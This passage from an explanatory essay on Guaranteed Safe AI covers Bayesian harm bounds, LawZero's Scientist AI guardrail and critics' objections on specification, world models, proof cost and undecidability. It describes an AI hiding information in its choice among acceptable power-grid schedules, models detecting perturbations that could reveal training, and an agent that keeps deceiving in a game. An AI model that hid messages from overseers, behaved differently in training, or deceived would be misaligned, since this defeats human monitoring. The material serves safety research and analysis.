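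$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \,\in\, \text{shortlist}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i).$$

Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 1 per cent and the designer wants 95 per cent confidence. The cut-off $\alpha$ must be below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. Three theories now have weights of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and the chance that an action causes harm is 0.1, 0.5 and 20 per cent under each respectively. The weighted average is only 0.16 per cent, but all three theories are on the shortlist, so the upper limit is 20 per cent. A guardrail with a risk threshold of 1 per cent would approve the action if it used the average and block it if it used the limit.

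The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The true theory is on a list that is finite or at least countable, with a prior weight above zero. To set the cut-off, the designer also needs a lower limit on that weight.
- The computer can calculate the weights and find the most pessimistic theory on the shortlist. For realistic problems it could only approximate both, and the proof doesn't cover the resulting errors.
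- Every theory assigns a probability to harm, so someone must have defined harm or supplied data from which a machine can learn what it is.

Unlike the sampling bounds in the previous section, the proof does not require observations to be independent or conditions to stay the same. A second result in the paper needs no cut-off, but it assumes independent observations and holds only after an unknown number of them.

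Bengio and Cohen's team tested the method on a game in which a player chooses one of ten options on each of up to 25 turns. The player seeks high rewards, but a reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. The player starts with 1,024 equally likely rules for how the options produce rewards, one of which is true. The team ran 10,000 games for each setting. A guardrail with a very small $\alpha$ prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, so the player earned little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent.

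The limit applies to each action separately, so a 10 per cent risk of an explosion per action would make one about 93 per cent likely over 25 turns. In the game, the true theory is always on the list, and 1,024 theories are few enough for a computer to check them all. The experiment therefore shows the trade-off between safety and usefulness in a setting where the assumptions that are hardest to satisfy are true by design.

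### Scientist AI

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build a predictor that could act as such a guardrail. LawZero started with \$40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 magazine article. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate the probability that another AI's action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high. The predictor is meant to be non-agentic, meaning it would have no goals of its own and would not choose its answers to influence what happens.

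In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to achieve this. The first is to label the training data so that "someone wrote that X" is a different statement from "X is true". The predictor can then explain why someone wrote a lie or a threat without learning to imitate it. The second is to train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people act on its answers. An ordinary chatbot, by contrast, may learn to flatter because its training rewards answers that people like.

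The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place:

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

Suppose all the predictors that random initialisation could produce are grouped by their score on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

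Bengio and Richardson's team argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They expect $C$ to be modest because training doesn't reward causing harm or having any other effect on the world. The inequality is simple once $C$ and $R$ are defined, so the safety case depends on these two arguments. The theorem gives no numerical value for either quantity. The design is also incomplete, because the paper sets requirements for labelling the data but has no finished method for doing it.

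The theorem also does not extend the 2024 bound to Scientist AI. The earlier proof relied on the most pessimistic plausible theory, whereas the new guardrail uses the predictor's estimate of the weighted average over theories, with a safety margin. An honest predictor could therefore miss a danger if its data contain little evidence of it. The paper's guarantee does not cover such mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that developers build on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and says the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

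In an experiment in LawZero's *Research*, researchers blanked out or added noise to an existing language model's internal activity as it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes blank out activity this way during training, so a model might be able to use the signal to recognise that it is in training. That is relevant to whether a model behaves the same way in training and in use, but the experiment does not measure how accurately a Scientist AI would predict harm. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

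## Objections to Guaranteed Safe AI and the replies

Neither LawZero nor ARIA has yet demonstrated a guarantee for a general-purpose system, so the case for Guaranteed Safe AI still depends on four assumptions: that people can specify harm precisely, that a world model can be accurate enough, that proofs will be practical to produce, and that no theorem rules such proofs out. Critics dispute all four. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers many of their objections. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment.

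### Specifying harm

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose building advanced AI that provably satisfies human-written requirements. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds took them to want machines that prove each sequence safe for humans, and said this would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular software-testing tool and likes formal verification, but thinks many papers overstate what it can do.

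Steve Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, replied that the proposal was much simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. A program can check that requirement by looking up each sequence. The board still has to judge which sequences are harmless, and the proof doesn't cover mistakes in that judgment. The machine also won't make any useful sequence that the board hasn't reviewed.

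No such list exists for "do no serious harm." Someone would have to decide which outcomes count as serious harm, over what period, and how far the AI system must have contributed to them. Even "do not misinform" is hard to define. Andrew Dickson, the critic whom Ammann quotes most, points out that a genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people.

Ammann replies that a specification need not capture everything people value. It can name the states a system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, and leave performance to a separate requirement. Sometimes it can require only that a cautious backup controller could still take over and restore safety. AI systems could also search a draft specification for surprising consequences, and people would then correct the draft.

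These are good answers for a power grid, but Ammann does not extend them to chatbots, because she thinks natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. The programme as it stands therefore offers little help to a developer who wants to bound how often a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent. In a comment under the post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed domains when discussing feasibility but about advanced AI in general when discussing importance. The complaint is fair, though Ammann connects the two by arguing that verified software, power grids and DNA screening would limit the damage an unverified model could do.

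A specification can also fail to cover what an output communicates. Suppose 1,024 schedules for a power grid all meet the specification. An AI system choosing among them could hide ten bits of information in its choice, and a year of schedules could carry a long message. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is unique, so that the system can only give that answer or withhold it. Where that is too strict, the designer could limit how much information the choice can carry. But a request for a letter or a computer program has very many acceptable answers, so this defence would rule out much of what people use general-purpose AI for.

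### The accuracy of the world model

Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a computer could derive what will happen. To predict precisely how a new virus will affect people, a modeller would have to simulate the virus and a human body together, over years. In 2022 researchers simulated one deliberately minimal cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Society is no easier to model, because a user might post a chatbot's answer online or put it in a political speech, and the modeller cannot know in advance whose minds to include.

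Dickson argues that existing successes of formal verification don't show that current methods can give quantitative safety guarantees for general-purpose AI. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Their proof covered bugs in the program, but not a defective transistor or the physical process of landing.

Hatfield-Dodds puts the objection more generally: a proof relative to a world model has only moved the problem, because someone must now show that the model matches the world. Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm in the model is at most $\varepsilon$, and the model's probability for any event can be wrong by up to $\delta$. Then

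$$P(\text{harm}) \le P_M(\text{harm}) + \delta \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and $\delta$ is one in a thousand, the limit is 0.001000001, or about one in a thousand. A better proof, with $\varepsilon$ at one in a trillion, would barely lower the limit. The designer needs a smaller $\delta$, but reducing it to one in a billion by trials alone would take billions of trials, enough to bound the risk without any proof. Engineers avoid needing so many trials when they can test parts separately and combine the results using well-established physics, as they could for the depot shuttle's sensors and brakes.

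Ammann answers that a model can be reliable without being exact. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows exactly what the temperature will be. For viruses, she would check every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. That requires modelling tiny patches of membrane instead of whole bodies. She accepts that such a cautious check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

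A cautious model replaces a single set of probabilities with a range. If the range contains the true probabilities, $\delta$ disappears from the formula, but the designer then needs grounds for believing the range is wide enough. Ammann's virus check, for instance, would not cover DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells by gene editing, a route that Dickson mentions. The check could support the claim that a virus will not enter cells in the modelled way, which is much narrower than the claim that a sequence is harmless.

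If the range is so wide that a person who reads a chatbot's answer might do anything, harm could follow any answer, and the verifier will approve none. If the designer narrows the range, the guarantee again depends on predicting people. Ammann herself says the approach is well suited to domains that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, but poorly suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Her reply largely succeeds for those well-understood domains.

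Hatfield-Dodds, in the same comment, calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible, and adds that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second point is mistaken because the guarantee depends on stated assumptions, and monitoring can show whether they still hold, as a road thermometer would for the shuttle. We don't yet know whether useful cautious models are feasible outside simple settings, and Hatfield-Dodds reasonably asks for a demonstration instead of more papers.

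Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

More data will not always repair a wrong model either. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI agents that learn from experience but cannot represent the truth. In one of its games, an agent gains 10 points for honesty and 100 for successful deception, but loses 100 if caught. Deception therefore earns more than honesty on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 45 per cent. If the true chance is 60 per cent but the agent cannot represent any chance above 10 per cent, its estimate stops at 10 per cent however often it gets caught. It keeps deceiving because it expects to gain 80 points a turn, but it loses 20 on average.

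Xu and colleagues say their definition of safe AI is considerably more concrete than the one in the 2024 paper on Guaranteed Safe AI. But their result concerns the agent's own beliefs, and a separate gatekeeper with an accurate model could still block the deceptive action. The result becomes a problem for the programme when the gatekeeper's model has the same defect. For example, the Bayesian bound requires the true theory to be on the list of candidate theories. If every theory on the list puts the risk at 10 per cent or less, the calculated limit can never exceed 10 per cent, regardless of the data.

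### The cost of proofs

Until recently, the work required for formal proofs was a good reason to doubt the whole programme. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware). Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved its roughly 8,700 lines of C code correct. The proof took about 20 person-years, including tool development, whereas designing and writing the kernel had taken about two. At that rate, proving ten million lines of code correct would take about 23,000 person-years, even if effort grew only in proportion to length.

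Ammann expected AI to change this. She noted that the best success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formalised mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. In July 2024 AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, had also solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

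If AI systems can write formal proofs as hard as those for olympiad problems, a shortage of people who can write such proofs need not keep the Guaranteed Safe AI programme small. The advocates have the stronger argument on this point, although results on olympiad problems do not show how much work it would take to verify ten million lines of code.

AlphaProof's results do not affect the first two premises. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof began, and none of the problems needed a model of the physical world. Dickson had granted that AI would help with proofs, but argued that the harder work comes earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann thinks AI can help there too, by suggesting parts of a model and finding counterexamples, while people audit the result. However, a small program can reject a faulty proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it,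 while no program can detect that a long and plausible world model omits a factor such as frost unless someone has already thought of that factor.

Even if proofs were easy to produce, someone would also have to establish that they describe the machine in use. The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a machine's circuits match those in its proof, or that a chatbot on a remote server is the one that somebody verified. Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie a certificate to a particular system, but acknowledges that people would also need to trust the hardware. Engineers can work on this problem, but they would need inspections and secure supply chains as well as mathematics.

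### Theorems about the limits of verification

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out safety guarantees altogether. They usually start from Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

For any program $q$, we can write a new program that first runs $q$ and then does something forbidden. If $q$ itself does nothing forbidden, the new program is unsafe exactly when $q$ finishes. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any such $q$ finishes, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this in general. In a 2021 article, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI.

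The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge gave the standard reply in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so it doesn't rule out predicting the particular ones engineers want to know about. A program that prints one sentence and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs, and CSER answers that engineers could in principle build one that doesn't.

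Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that a standard neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input and then stops. A checker could in principle try every input, so for a network on its own the obstacle is the amount of computation needed, not the theorem. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI from parts with proven properties, or adding a judge program that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. Whoever writes the judge still faces the problem of specifying harm.

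An AI agent that writes and runs its own code is closer to the case Rice had in mind. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that must approve or reject such code. If a program will eventually do something forbidden, the gatekeeper can find this out by running it long enough. But no checking procedure can confirm the safety of every program that never does. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and do the forbidden thing if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote.

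With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program in isolation for the whole period. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take nearly that long on some programs. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Pérez-Acle also shows what remains possible. Let $P$ be the set of safe programs, $O$ the ones that the gatekeeper must accept because users need them, and $A$ the ones it does accept. The gatekeeper does its job if

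$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

Guaranteed Safe AI needs a test that always finishes, accepts every program in $O$ and rejects every unsafe one, but the test may also reject some safe programs. Linux already uses such a checker, eBPF, which admits only kernel extensions it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A 128-step test caught every violation among the programs whose true status Pérez-Acle could determine. Hard cases were rare unless someone designed them, but an adversary can be expected to do so.

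Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a self-modifying system certified today will still be safe after its next change. The paper concludes that verifiably safe general AI is structurally impossible, a stronger claim than the "not yet" of Bengio's experts. This conclusion goes further than the proof, because Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed system can be verified at one moment. A gatekeeper could therefore demand a new proof before every change and refuse changes that lack one. The conclusion also relies on counting any system whose behaviour has stopped evolving as narrow, which would seem to include a chatbot with fixed parameters, however many tasks it can do.

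The result in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) depends on a different definition of generality. The paper calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and general if it can solve every problem that a human can provably solve. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that queries the system about whether the program will finish, and runs forever if the answer is yes. A safe system can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false. People who trust the system can therefore work out that the program will finish, although the system can never say so. No system can have all three properties, but a gatekeeper doesn't need to be general in this sense. Panigrahy and Sharan note that practical systems may rely on looser definitions.

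*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims that no fixed verifier can certify all acceptable behaviour beyond some level of complexity, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the behaviour. The proof shows only that a verifier cannot prove both that a sufficiently complex behaviour is acceptable and that it is that complex. The verifier may still be able to prove that the behaviour is acceptable, which is all that safety requires. For example, if the rule is that a description must begin with a zero, a verifier can check the first digit of any description, however complex the rest is.

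These theorems rule out a universal checker, but not a proof about a system designed to be verifiable. They also imply that any reliable gatekeeper for unrestricted code will reject some safe programs. They do not establish how much useful behaviour such a gatekeeper would block in practice.

### Proof and threat modelling

Omohundro thinks critics have the burden of argument backwards. In reply to Hatfield-Dodds, he writes that formal verification doesn't make security easy, but that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every weakness. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people are very confident that it is, and argue that only proof can guarantee the second.

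This argument is strong for software that an attacker can reach only through known digital channels, because a proof covers every input, including the ones that testers missed. It is weaker for everything else. Omohundro acknowledges that proofs against physical attack need a model of the device and a specified class of adversary. A capable adversary has reason to look for a method outside that class.

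Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. For example, if AI systems are built only as tools that answer questions, as some propose, someone will ask the tool which action would be best, request the answer as commands for a robot, and put the request in a loop. This turns the tool into an agent, even if every part of the original design came with a proof.

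The two methods can work together. Suppose a team has proved that a DNA synthesiser makes only the sequences on an approved list. An analyst who asks how an attacker would respond will soon think of the people who maintain the list. The team could then require two signatures for every addition and prove that the software enforces the rule. It could not prove that two people will turn down a plausible request, so it would still have to estimate that risk.
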